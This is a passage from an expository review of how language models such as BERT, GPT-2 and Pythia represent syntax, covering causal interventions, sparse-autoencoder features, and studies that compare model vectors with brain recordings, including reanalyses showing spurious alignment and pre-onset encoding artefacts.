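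Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8 percent. The edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing the vector the other way lowered it by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points in sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb. The edits had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and editing random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

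Probes could detect the boundary at every layer, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers. The model apparently did not use the boundary information in the other layers. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about such negative results because the later layers are not linear.

Hao and Linzen got a much larger effect by reversing grammatical number itself. When they edited every word's vector at layer 8, BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb fell from 91.7 percent to 15.4 percent. When they edited only the subject's vector, accuracy was 57.5 percent. The difference came from sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In these sentences, the vectors of several words encoded the subject's number. In sentences without such a cue, editing the subject alone in the lower layers brought accuracy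 close to zero. A researcher who edits only one word could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that word's number.

Because BERT reads in both directions, neither experiment is evidence of anticipation.

### Agreement in GPT-2

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) intervened on GPT-2 itself, in all four sizes and a smaller compressed version. They took beginnings such as "The mother behind the cars" and recorded each neuron's value when the subject was changed to "mothers". They then ran the original beginning with one neuron at a time set to its recorded value, and measured how much the probability of "approve" rose relative to that of "approves".

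When the verb came directly after its subject, the most influential neurons had larger effects in higher layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for the two cases. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero above the lowest layer, so most of the pattern comes from training.

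Adding an adverb, as in "The kids gently", strengthened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that the adverb signals that a verb is about to appear. If so, GPT-2 applies agreement more strongly when it predicts an upcoming verb.

Changing one neuron at a time can miss groups that work together. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that carry out separate attention operations in parallel. Africa ranked the 144 heads by how much each affected the choice of verb, added them to the group one by one, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from randomly chosen prompts. With only 12 heads working normally, the model chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the full model.

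This result doesn't show that the 12 heads compute agreement, because every subject in that test was a single name such as "Alice" and the form ending in "-s" was always correct. Heads that favoured "walks" after any subject would have scored perfectly. With plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", an expanded group of 23 heads got 53 percent right, against 88 percent for the full model. When Africa combined all the complications, including negation and irregular verbs, 125 heads reached only 80 percent, against 100 percent for the full model. The example prompts don't put another noun between the subject and its verb, so they don't test whether GPT-2 can keep track of the subject's number across intervening words.

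Africa acknowledges that the search left out the feedforward networks and could miss heads that matter only in combination. Many heads in the later layers attended mainly to the first word and may have little to do with agreement.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) provides stronger evidence from GPT-2 small, medium and large and three newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. Schiffman looked for directions along which the models' vectors varied a lot and small changes affected the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", without training a probe. A single direction was enough in each model. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models produce verbs of the wrong number, even when generating text freely.

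GPT-2 clearly uses this direction, but the direction may encode the verb form GPT-2 is about to produce rather than whether the subject is singular or plural. In the last layer, a direction that favours "are" over "is" has to exist, because the final matrix gives each word its own score.

Yao and colleagues traced how Pythia-1b, a model of about a billion parameters, makes a verb agree with its subject. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of the agreement signal. The head brings the subject's number to the last word before the verb, such as "cabinet", along a single direction, so the words in between don't need to carry it. But "cabinet" might be followed by "in the hall" rather than a verb, so bringing the number there prepares for a verb that may not come next.

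Yao and colleagues also followed the model through its training. It learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training, and its accuracy changed little after that, from 99.0 to 94.8 percent, but the computation moved from two attention heads to a different one. Models can therefore reach similar grammar scores through different internal mechanisms, which is another reason to expect probe accuracy and behaviour to be only loosely related.

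All of these experiments compare two forms of a verb. They show that information from the subject affects which form a model predicts, but they don't show whether the model predicts that a verb is coming.

### Features for two readings

Garden-path sentences test a broader expectation, because the two readings call for different structures. Eisape and colleagues had already shifted GPT-2's predictions on such sentences with edits guided by their parsing probe. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller object that this probe assumes a parsing mechanism that the model itself is unlikely to have. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a vector into features without any grammatical labels:

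f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the model's vector, f is a much longer list of features, and x̂ is the version of x rebuilt from f. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training rewards rebuilding x accurately with as few active features as possible, so a feature often responds to one recognisable thing.

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m, a smaller model than GPT-2 small, and Gemma-2-2b. They used 24 sentence beginnings like "After the politician signed the bill" and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song". If the next word is "was", the last noun has to be the subject of a new clause. A comma after the "signed" beginnings, or a full stop after the "knew" beginnings, suggests that the noun is an object. Pythia's predictions favored the object reading for the "signed" beginnings and the new-clause reading for the "knew" beginnings.

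They estimated how much each feature affected this preference. In Pythia, 65 features passed their threshold for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences. They labelled all of these by hand. Most were shallow, responding only to a single word. One responded only to "the", which favours neither reading but still affected the prediction. Features in the later layers were more often syntactic, responding to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. One was active wherever a subordinate clause could end, given the words so far. That is part of a parse state, because it affects whether a main clause can begin next. Some features had no clear interpretation.

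To test whether Pythia uses the syntactic features, Hanna and Mueller changed them in the "signed" sentences. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off. They also moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Pythia's preference reversed, and a corresponding edit reversed it in the "knew" sentences too. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The edits also worked on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type.

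The result for Gemma was less clear. In the "knew" sentences, the edit raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to a billionth. The full stop became more likely than "was", but almost all of the probability went to other words.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test of agreement in Pythia-70m. A feature that marks plural nouns for people and animals is partly responsible for the model's predictions of plural verbs. Removing the feature from a subject or adding it to one changes how strongly the model favours plural verbs.

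Pythia also seems to represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence at once. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both. As Hanna and Mueller note, this doesn't mean that Pythia recognises the readings as competing alternatives. Eisape and colleagues' MAP probe also gave both readings some probability in Pythia, but it usually did so for unambiguous sentences too, so this result adds little evidence.

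The MAP probe is more informative about whether probes detect what a model uses. Hanna and Mueller compared the features that most influenced the probe with those that influenced Pythia's predictions. In two of the layers with syntactic features, the overlap was 35 to 45 percent, while random features would hardly overlap. The probe therefore used some of the same information that Pythia used to predict the next word, along with much other information.

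The labelled features are only part of the mechanism. When Hanna and Mueller switched off most of the other features, the "knew" features reproduced only 20 percent of Pythia's preference. The "signed" features produced a preference that was 3.48 times too strong, probably because features that push the other way were missing. Reproducing the preference accurately would take many hundreds of features.

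Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. Gemma answered questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" fairly well after garden-path sentences, getting 83.3 percent right for the "knew" type and 70.9 percent for the "signed" type. However, the features it used to answer barely overlapped with those it used to predict the next word, and many simply made the answer "Yes" more likely. Changing the syntactic features had little effect on its answers.

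## Word vectors against hand-built measures in predicting brain activity

Interventions can show that a model uses some piece of sentence structure, but not that people use anything like it. To compare models with people, researchers record brain activity while people hear or read a text. They then fit regressions, called encoding models, to predict the recordings, once from a language model's vectors and once from hand-built measures such as node counts. If GPT-2's vectors contain much the same parse state as a listener builds, they should predict whatever activity the hand-built measures predict, and probably more, because a few counts leave out most of a tree.

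### Dividing up the explained variance

The comparison takes three encoding models, fitted and tested on the same words: one with the hand-built measures (H), one with GPT-2's vectors (G) and one with both. Their R² values on unseen text give

unique to GPT-2 = R²(H and G) − R²(H)

unique to the hand-built measures = R²(H and G) − R²(G)

shared = R²(H) + R²(G) − R²(H and G)

Researchers call this variance partitioning. Suppose the hand-built measures explain 3 percent of the variance at some point in the brain, GPT-2's vectors explain 5 percent, and both together explain 6 percent. Then 3 percent is unique to GPT-2, 1 percent is unique to the hand-built measures, and 2 percent is shared.

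The shared part could be syntax or anything else that both sets of numbers correlate with, such as a word's position in the sentence. The subtraction can also give impossible answers. If overfitting lowered the combined model's result to 4.5 percent, the hand-built measures would have a unique share of −0.5 percent.

Scores of a few percent are normal, since much of the variation in a brain recording is unrelated to the text. Some researchers therefore divide each score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach.

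Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Blood oxygen changes several seconds after the brain activity that causes it, and a scanner often takes only one image every two seconds, so each image mixes the responses to several words. This makes it hard to separate what a reader expected from what the reader saw a moment later.

### Trees against vectors

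A node count measures the effort of building syntactic structure but not the structure itself, so Reddy and Wehbe (2020), in *Syntactic representations in the human brain*, turned the trees into vectors. They made three vectors for each word. The first described the largest phrase that the word completes. The second described the parts of the finished tree needed to derive the words so far. The third came from a parser that had received only those words.

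The study used fMRI recordings of people reading a book chapter one word at a time. The researchers started with an encoding model based on punctuation, then added node count and other measures of effort, then word classes and dependency labels, then one kind of tree vector, and finally vectors from BERT. After each stage, they tested whether R² had risen by more than chance.

The effort measures improved the predictions in relatively few parts of the brain. Word classes and dependency labels added much more, as did the incomplete-tree vectors. Adding BERT's vectors to all of these improved the predictions further, in many of the same regions. Node counts carried little information about a tree's structure. A classifier using them predicted the label of the phrase two levels above a word correctly 51 percent of the time, the same as always guessing the most common label, while one using word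 classes and dependency labels was right 92 percent of the time.

The incomplete-tree vectors predicted activity better than the vectors for completed phrases, which Reddy and Wehbe take as a hint that upcoming syntax helps predict current brain activity. But the evidence for anticipation is weak. The incomplete trees come from the finished sentence, so they contain information about words the reader was about to see, and fMRI blurs the responses to those words into the response to the current one. The parser's vectors, which had no access to later words, did worse. Reddy and Wehbe suggest that the parser was inaccurate, but its vectors would also do worse if the incomplete-tree vectors' advantage came from the later words themselves.

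Adding features in a fixed order also credits all the shared variance to whichever feature was added first. The study shows that BERT's vectors contain something the trees lack, but it doesn't test whether the trees add anything to BERT. The study's classifier scored only 52 percent with BERT's vectors on the phrase-label task, although structural probes recover most of a sentence's tree from BERT. One chapter was probably too little text for a classifier with so many weights, and it may have been too little for the encoding models as well.

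*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores directly. The study used fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories, and tested each encoding model on a segment of the story it hadn't been fitted to. The hand-built features were word classes and dependency links. The regression also included the rates of words and speech sounds, but these did not count towards the score.

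BERT's vectors predicted brain activity better than the hand-built features in nine of ten language regions. They also outperformed a measure of effort from a modern incremental parser in almost all of those regions. The overall pattern was the same with GPT-2, so the pattern doesn't depend on BERT's access to later words.

BERT supplied 9,216 numbers per image to the regression, so its advantage might be due to size alone. Kumar and colleagues tested this using attention heads. For each type of dependency, such as the link between a verb and its object, they found the head whose output identified it best and reduced that output to a single number. This number still predicted brain activity better than a simple marker of whether the dependency was present. The two measures were highly correlated, but the head's was graded and varied with the story. That variation could reflect a better description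 of syntax, or it could reflect meaning. For example, "bit" and "vet" are a verb and its object, just like "opened" and "door", but a head's output may differ between the two pairs for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Attention heads that identified dependencies well also tended to predict activity well in some regions, including the angular gyrus at the back of the brain, but hardly at all in the middle of the frontal lobe. Shuffling entries across heads removed this relationship. How far back in the text a head attends was also closely related to which regions it fitted, with a correlation of 0.77 along the main pattern in GPT-2. Some of the match may therefore come from how much context a head covers rather than the grammar it tracks.

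### Taking the meaning out of GPT-2

Another approach starts with GPT-2's own vectors and removes everything except syntax. In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) did this by averaging. For each sentence of a story, they generated ten others with the same word classes and dependency links but different words. For "the dog bit the vet", one might be "a girl read the book". They then averaged GPT-2's vectors at each position:

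syntactic vector = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀) / 10

Averaging should largely cancel out the meanings, which differ from sentence to sentence, and keep the structure the sentences share. As a check, Caucheteux and colleagues tried to decode four properties of a word from the averages. They could recover its class and its depth in the syntax tree, but not its frequency or its category of meaning.

The fMRI recordings came from 345 people who had listened to 27 stories, about 4.6 hours in total. Caucheteux and colleagues averaged the activity of everyone who had heard the same story. They used vectors from the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers and scored them by how much they improved predictions over a regression on the rate and type of speech sounds. In several language areas, the full vectors scored almost twice as high as GPT-2's static starting vectors. The syntactic vectors also predicted activity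 in many regions on both sides of the brain, and those made from the ninth layer did so better than those made from the starting layer. The starting layer's syntactic vectors contain little more than word classes, so the ninth layer's advantage should reflect how the words combine.

The score labeled semantic is the full vectors' score minus the syntactic vectors' score, so it also includes tone, style and any aspects of syntax that the averaging lost. In addition, the scores are correlations, which don't divide into parts as variance does.

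Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, removed the meaning from the text before training. They trained small GPT-2 models, with four layers instead of twelve, on three versions of a large collection of novels. The first was the ordinary text. The second kept only content words, and they altered the model trained on it so that it couldn't use word order. In the third, they replaced each word with a code for its class, its grammatical form and the number of phrases that end at it. A model trained on these codes can learn that an article usually comes before a noun, but nothing about dogs or vets.

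They then used each model's vectors to predict the brain activity of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Most regions involved in understanding language responded to both syntactic and semantic features, but the balance varied by region. The regions best predicted by syntactic features and those best predicted by semantic features were further apart in the left hemisphere than in the right.

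This design combines hand-built codes with learned vectors. A GPT-2 model learns to predict each code from the earlier ones, so its vectors should contain purely grammatical expectations. But the number of phrases that close at a word can depend on later words, as it does at "left" in "even though the band left the party", so the codes give the model information that a listener doesn't yet have. The model's success is also not conclusive evidence about OpenAI's GPT-2, which was not trained on such codes.

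### Predictions reduced to single numbers

Some studies use GPT-2's predictions instead of its vectors. Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022), in *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, state that they used GPT-2 only as a tool for measuring how expected each word was. They used EEG recordings of 19 people listening to an audiobook for an hour, and nine hours of MEG from three others.

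They first tested whether people predict all the time or only when the next word is fairly obvious. A regression that included the surprisal of every word predicted brain activity better than one that included surprisal only for words in the most constraining contexts, and better than one with no measure of prediction.

They then separated surprise about grammar from surprise about meaning and speech sounds. For grammar, they calculated the surprisal of each word's class by adding up GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word in that class, much as Arehalli and colleagues did with supertags. In all three people with MEG recordings, word-class surprisal explained variance that overall surprisal and the other measures did not, mainly in parts of the temporal lobe associated with syntax.

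So GPT-2's word probabilities contain grammatical predictions that match some brain activity, but the probabilities don't show how GPT-2 makes those predictions. As Heilbron and colleagues note, a prediction about a word's class need not come from syntax.

Weissbart and Martin (2024), in *The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency neural dynamics*, directly compared prediction measures with tree measures. They recorded MEG from 25 people listening to Dutch stories, with French stories as a comparison. The tree measures were depth and the number of phrases that close at each word. The prediction measures, taken from a GPT model, were surprisal and entropy, the uncertainty about the next word. To leave a measure out of a regression without changing the number of predictors, they moved its values to the wrong words.

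At every range of frequencies Weissbart and Martin tested, the regression with all four measures beat those with only the tree measures or only the GPT measures. The tree measures did better than the GPT measures for the slowest activity, below 4 cycles per second, and the two sets did about equally well at other frequencies. Weissbart and Martin also examined how the strength of fast activity varies with the phase of slow waves. All four measures affected this coupling between the slowest waves and activity at 15 to 25 cycles per second. Only entropy and closing phrases affected the coupling between slightly faster waves and activity above 30 cycles per second.

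They conclude that the brain uses structure and statistics inseparably, but the regression scores show only that each set of measures explains some brain activity that the other does not. Their controls included the loudness of the speech but not the strength of spoken boundaries, and when Coopmans and colleagues added boundary strength, the effect of closing phrases shrank. The scores also don't show that GPT lacks the structure in the tree measures. Surprisal and entropy are only two numbers computed from a vector of hundreds, so a tree measure could greatly improve predictions made from them without improving predictions made from the full vector.

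*Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025) suggests that phrase boundaries affect brain responses in a way surprisal doesn't capture. The study used MEG to measure responses to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. In three experiments, the response to surprisal was stronger for morphemes inside a phrase than for those just after a phrase boundary, and the difference also depended on how certain the boundary was. Zou and colleagues found the same effect in recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, made while people listened to English stories.

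They conclude that people predict more precisely within a phrase. ESI (2026), the Frankfurt research institute where part of the team works, attributes this to limited working memory and concludes that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. Language model training, by contrast, gives errors the same weight wherever phrase boundaries fall, and the definition of surprisal does not give a bit less weight after a boundary.

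This is good evidence that surprisal doesn't fully explain how people respond to words. GPT-2's vectors could still mark every phrase boundary correctly even though people react differently to its probabilities there, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 ignores boundaries. The next step would be to test whether a probe can recover the certainty of a boundary from the vectors, and whether adding the probe's estimate to surprisal reproduces the human pattern.

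### Slow drift and shuffled sentences

The best-known claim about GPT-2 and the brain comes from a 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, accounting for all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and even untrained models did surprisingly well. Many people took these results as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, is built around predicting words.

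Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. In the first, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time during fMRI. In the second, five people with electrodes on the brain read 52 eight-word sentences. In the third, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

The 2021 study split the data at random, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training data while the second was in the test data. Brain signals drift slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, which makes neighbouring measurements alike. A regression can therefore predict the second sentence's activity using only the information that it falls between the other two.

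To measure how much random splits distort the scores, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives sentences in the same passage similar vectors, with closer sentences getting more similar ones, and gives sentences in different passages unrelated vectors. With random splits, this model did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 50 percent in the electrode recordings and nearly all of it in the stories. When they instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the model's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

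Random splits also changed which layers scored best, so using them to find GPT-2's most human-like syntax would have led to the wrong layers. For the passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with random splits, while the middle layers did when the researchers held out whole passages. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the word vectors.

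### Position and sentence length

A correct split removes the drift, but other simple explanations remain. In a preprint of the same work, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, asked how much of GPT-2 XL's fit to the passages simpler features could explain:

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(simple and GPT-2) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT-2)

In the invented illustration above, the hand-built measures would account for 1 − 0.03/0.05, or 40 percent, of GPT-2's fit. These are the results for the two experiments in the passage data, with each row adding to the features above it:

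| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Syntactic vectors | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The syntactic vectors were averages across 100 sentences with the same structure, like those of Caucheteux and colleagues. They accounted for only another 4 to 5 percentage points. This figure may be too high, because Feghhi and colleagues used the test data to choose the best combination of features at each point in the brain, so adding a feature could never bring the score below that of the simple features alone.

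The 2026 paper found that position, word count and, for the passages, static GloVe vectors accounted for over 80 percent of GPT-2 XL's fit to all three datasets. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved the predictions at about 3 percent of the points in the passage data and 5 percent of the electrodes, and nowhere in the stories. For the syntactic vectors alone, position and word count accounted for over 80 percent of the fit to the passages, and adding the vectors significantly improved the predictions almost nowhere.

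Position and word count also explained nearly all the brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. According to Feghhi and colleagues, the position information comes from GPT-2's position vectors, and the word-count information comes from the first layer's feedforward network, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Summing the vectors of a sentence's words therefore gives larger totals for longer sentences. So the ability of untrained networks to predict brain activity is not evidence that GPT-2's design makes its computations like the brain's.

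However, a regression on position can predict brain activity because position correlates with the parse state. Hadidi and colleagues point out that many of the 52 eight-word sentences have similar structures, so a word's grammatical role can often be predicted from its position. In recordings of those sentences, activity at many electrodes also rises through the sentence as its meaning builds up. The data are too limited to separate position from syntax, so they don't show that the brain or GPT-2 lacks syntax.

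The small samples also count against GPT-2 XL's long vectors, even with separate ridge penalties. The second passage experiment has only 243 sentences.

### Which results survive

The main conclusions of the 2021 study do not hold on these three sets. Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable relation between how well contextual models predict words and how well they fit brain activity, and no consistent advantage for left-to-right models. The earlier advantage came partly from the random splits and partly from using only the vector at the last token, which in the passages is always a full stop. Even with whole passages held out, left-to-right models were significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51 percent of comparisons when only that vector was used, but in under 10 percent when vectors were averaged or summed over all the words.

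Later studies that used the same recordings with random splits are also in doubt. Attempts to separate syntax from meaning with the passage data are in doubt too, because simple features explain most of the fit for both syntax and meaning.

Contextual vectors still beat static ones on all three sets, although static vectors contain no information about position, which may account for some of the difference. Hadidi and colleagues stress that their criticism does not apply to the whole field. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had split the data at random. Several studies with more listeners and longer stories also report that better word prediction goes with a better fit.

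Caucheteux and colleagues' result holds up fairly well. They held out continuous stretches of about two and a half minutes, and they also ran GPT-2 on random, well-formed sentences that matched those in the stories in length and position but not in structure. The vectors from these control sentences predicted brain activity less well than the syntactic vectors did. The remaining worry is noise, because averaging ten sentences gives a cleaner vector than one sentence does. The comparison is fair only if the control sentences are averaged in the same way.

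Kumar and colleagues also tested on held-out segments and controlled for word rate. Their finding that vectors predict brain activity better than simple markers of word class and dependency probably holds. Syntax is less clearly the reason, since static word vectors explained so much of GPT-2 XL's fit to the passages. Heilbron and colleagues and Weissbart and Martin used a few specific numbers instead of whole vectors, so the reanalysis doesn't directly apply to their results. Position could still affect those results, since uncertainty about the next word and the number of closing phrases both change over a sentence.

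### What a better fit can show about GPT-2

The abstract of *Beyond next-word prediction* gives two possible explanations for why word vectors predict brain activity. People and models may respond to the same statistical patterns, or models may have developed some of the same linguistic representations as people. A high prediction score is consistent with both explanations, so the score alone can't show which is correct.

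The unique part of GPT-2's score, which is what its vectors predict beyond the hand-built measures, is especially easy to misread. The more completely those measures describe syntax, the less likely the unique part is to be syntax. If node counts are the only hand-built measure, GPT-2 could score higher because its vectors identify the words. A unique part for the hand-built measures is more informative, because it means the regression couldn't get that structure from GPT-2's vectors. Even so, GPT-2 may encode the structure nonlinearly, in another layer, or too faintly to detect with so little data.

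The most convincing evidence for shared syntax would be variance in brain activity that both GPT-2's vectors and tree measures explain, and that position, sentence length, pauses and static vectors can't. For this evidence to bear on upcoming structure, the tree measures would also have to be computed from the prefix alone. None of the studies above meets all these conditions. A probe tests what GPT-2 encodes more directly, because it predicts the structure itself rather than a noisy signal that many other things affect. Brain recordings add a test of whether people track the same structure.

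Researchers could test whether the encoding model's fit to brain activity depends on information about open clauses by editing GPT-2's word vectors before fitting the model. They could remove the directions that a probe uses to detect an open clause, as Hao and Linzen did for grammatical number, and compare the loss of fit with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. A larger loss at words inside open clauses, with position held constant, would link the fit to that information. It still wouldn't show that GPT-2 uses the information to predict words, because fitting the regression doesn't involve running GPT-2's remaining layers.

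## Brain activity before a word is heard

A person who has heard "the dog bit the" may already expect "vet", or at least a noun. Researchers look for such expectations by using a word's vector to predict brain activity from before the word began, which they call pre-onset encoding. If the prediction succeeds, the brain may have been preparing for the word, or the vector may only carry information about what the person was hearing at the time, because words are related to the words before them. The same ambiguity applies to a probe that links GPT-2's vectors to later structure.

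### Two findings that look like prediction

Researchers use an ordinary encoding model but fit a separate regression for each of many moments before and after the word begins.

Goldstein and colleagues applied this to nine people with epilepsy who listened to the podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, GloVe vectors predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, although they predicted it best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began. GPT-2's vectors predicted activity as early as four seconds before a word began, and even arbitrary vectors predicted activity before the word began.

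Goldstein and colleagues also found that pre-onset encoding was stronger for words that GPT-2 had guessed correctly. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, the vector of its guess predicted activity before onset, and the vector of the actual word predicted activity afterwards. They conclude that the early activity reflects what listeners expected to hear. GPT-2's guesses approximate people's reasonably well. Another 50 people tried to guess every word of the podcast and were right 28 percent of the time on average. How often they guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimate of its predictability.

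Goldstein and colleagues also tried to rule out relations between neighbouring words as the explanation for pre-onset encoding. The encoding remained when they removed repeated word pairs from the data and, in a separate analysis, when they removed the previous word's information from each GloVe vector. Arbitrary vectors for the previous and upcoming words together also predicted activity better than the previous word's vector alone.

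### Adding the vectors of future words

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked further ahead. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories, from the same collection as their 2021 study. For each word, they combined GPT-2's eighth-layer vector X with a forecast window W(d), which consists of the vectors of seven consecutive words, the last of them d words ahead. They then measured how much the window helped:

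forecast score(d) = r(X and W(d)) − r(X)

The score was highest at a distance of 8 words, or about 3.15 seconds of speech, where the window raised the correlation with brain activity by 23 percent on average. Random vectors didn't raise the correlation. Replacing the real future words with words GPT-2 generated gave similar but smaller gains.

To separate syntax from meaning, Caucheteux and colleagues averaged GPT-2's vectors as in the 2021 study, but over ten possible continuations at each word. They treated what remained of the real vectors as meaning. Semantic windows improved predictions of brain activity most at a distance of 8 words, and syntactic windows at 5. Distant syntactic windows made predictions worse than using no window, so the researchers conclude that their data show no detectable long-range syntactic forecast.

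The result doesn't show that the brain predicts syntax five words in advance, because the seven-word window that ends five words ahead also contains the current word and the previous one. The continuations also had the same structure as the words that actually came next, and a listener couldn't have known that structure for certain.

Another problem is that GPT-2's vector for a word eight places ahead depends on every word before it, including those the listener has just heard. Adding it to the regression therefore adds information about the present and the past as well as the future. The slowness of fMRI also matters, since each image covers about four words at the stories' average speed.

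### The same analysis without a brain

Relations between words can produce pre-onset encoding even if the brain predicts nothing. Suppose a brain responds only to words it has already heard, and each word's vector is a single number that correlates at 0.3 with the previous word's number. Suppose also that the previous word's number correlates at 0.2 with the brain's response to that word. If nothing else links the upcoming word's number to that response, the two will correlate at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

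In a simpler case, Demarchi and colleagues decoded tones from MEG recordings before the tones sounded, and concluded that listeners' brains had activated them in advance. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation*, a reanalysis of the recordings, attributes the result to the tone sequences. The most likely next tone was also physically similar to the previous one, so the decoder could score above chance using only the brain's response to the previous tone.

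Speech contains many more such links. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) give three examples. The words in "pine tree" are related in meaning, those in "he goes" are related by grammar, and those in "Sherlock Holmes" simply tend to occur together. To find out how much these links matter, they used passive control systems, signals that carry the text but can't predict. If both of Goldstein and colleagues' findings appear in such a signal, finding them in the brain isn't evidence of prediction.

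Schönmann and colleagues first repeated the original analysis on two sets of MEG recordings. In one, three people each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, 85,719 words in all. In the other, 27 people listened to four stories totalling 7,745 words, spoken by a computer at varying speeds. The analysis used vectors from the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, GloVe vectors and arbitrary vectors. In both datasets, all three predicted brain activity recorded before a word began. GPT-2's vectors predicted it best and the arbitrary vectors worst.

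They tested the effect of predictability only with GloVe vectors, because GPT-2's vectors blend in earlier words, which makes the timing hard to interpret. A word counted as predictable if it was GPT-2 XL's first guess. In the Sherlock Holmes recordings, pre-onset encoding was stronger for predictable words in all three listeners:

| Listener | Time before onset | Gain in correlation | Relative gain |
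|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 575 ms | 0.004 | 17% |
| 2 | from 525 ms | 0.006 | 25% |
| 3 | 1,400 to 300 ms | 0.011 | 46% |

These effects are tiny in absolute terms. The figures imply a correlation of only about 0.024 for unpredictable words in each listener.

Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain data with word vectors. At each moment, they used regression to predict the vector of the word being spoken from the vector of a word spoken up to two seconds later. This worked with both GloVe and arbitrary vectors, and with GloVe it worked better when the later word was predictable.

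It also worked with GPT-2's vectors, but those aren't a passive control, because GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word. If its vector at "the" already contains information about "dog", that could partly explain why the vector at "dog" predicts it. The argument therefore depends on the static and arbitrary vectors.

The second control was the sound of the speech. The researchers described the sound of each word with nine numbers: its average strength in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. They then used the vector of the upcoming word to predict the sound of earlier ones. The sound involves no prediction of upcoming words, but it is still related to them. For example, a noun often follows an unstressed word such as "the" or "of", so a noun's vector may predict a quiet sound just before it.

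They ran this control on both sets of stories and on Goldstein and colleagues' podcast. In the podcast, the kinds of words that came before predictable words tended to differ from those that came before unpredictable ones, so they drew 100 random samples that balanced the two groups. The table compares the results for brain activity and sound, and also includes Goldstein and colleagues' own results for brain activity during the podcast.

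| Recording | Brain activity before onset | Stronger if predictable | Sound before onset | Stronger if predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes, 3 listeners | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four stories, 27 listeners | yes | no | yes | no |
| Podcast, 9 listeners | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the middle row, the effect of predictability was missing from both the brain data of the 27 listeners and the sound. Schönmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that pre-onset encoding follows the regularities of the speech. They find this more convincing than the other obvious explanation, that each of these listeners provided less than a tenth as much data.

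It isn't a clean test, however. The GloVe vectors for these stories did show the effect of predictability, so the regularity was present in the words. A brain that passively registered each word's identity should have shown it too, unless the recordings were too noisy. The sound measurements were also worse in this dataset, because the researchers didn't know when each word ended and had to include the silence after it.

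### Why the usual corrections fail

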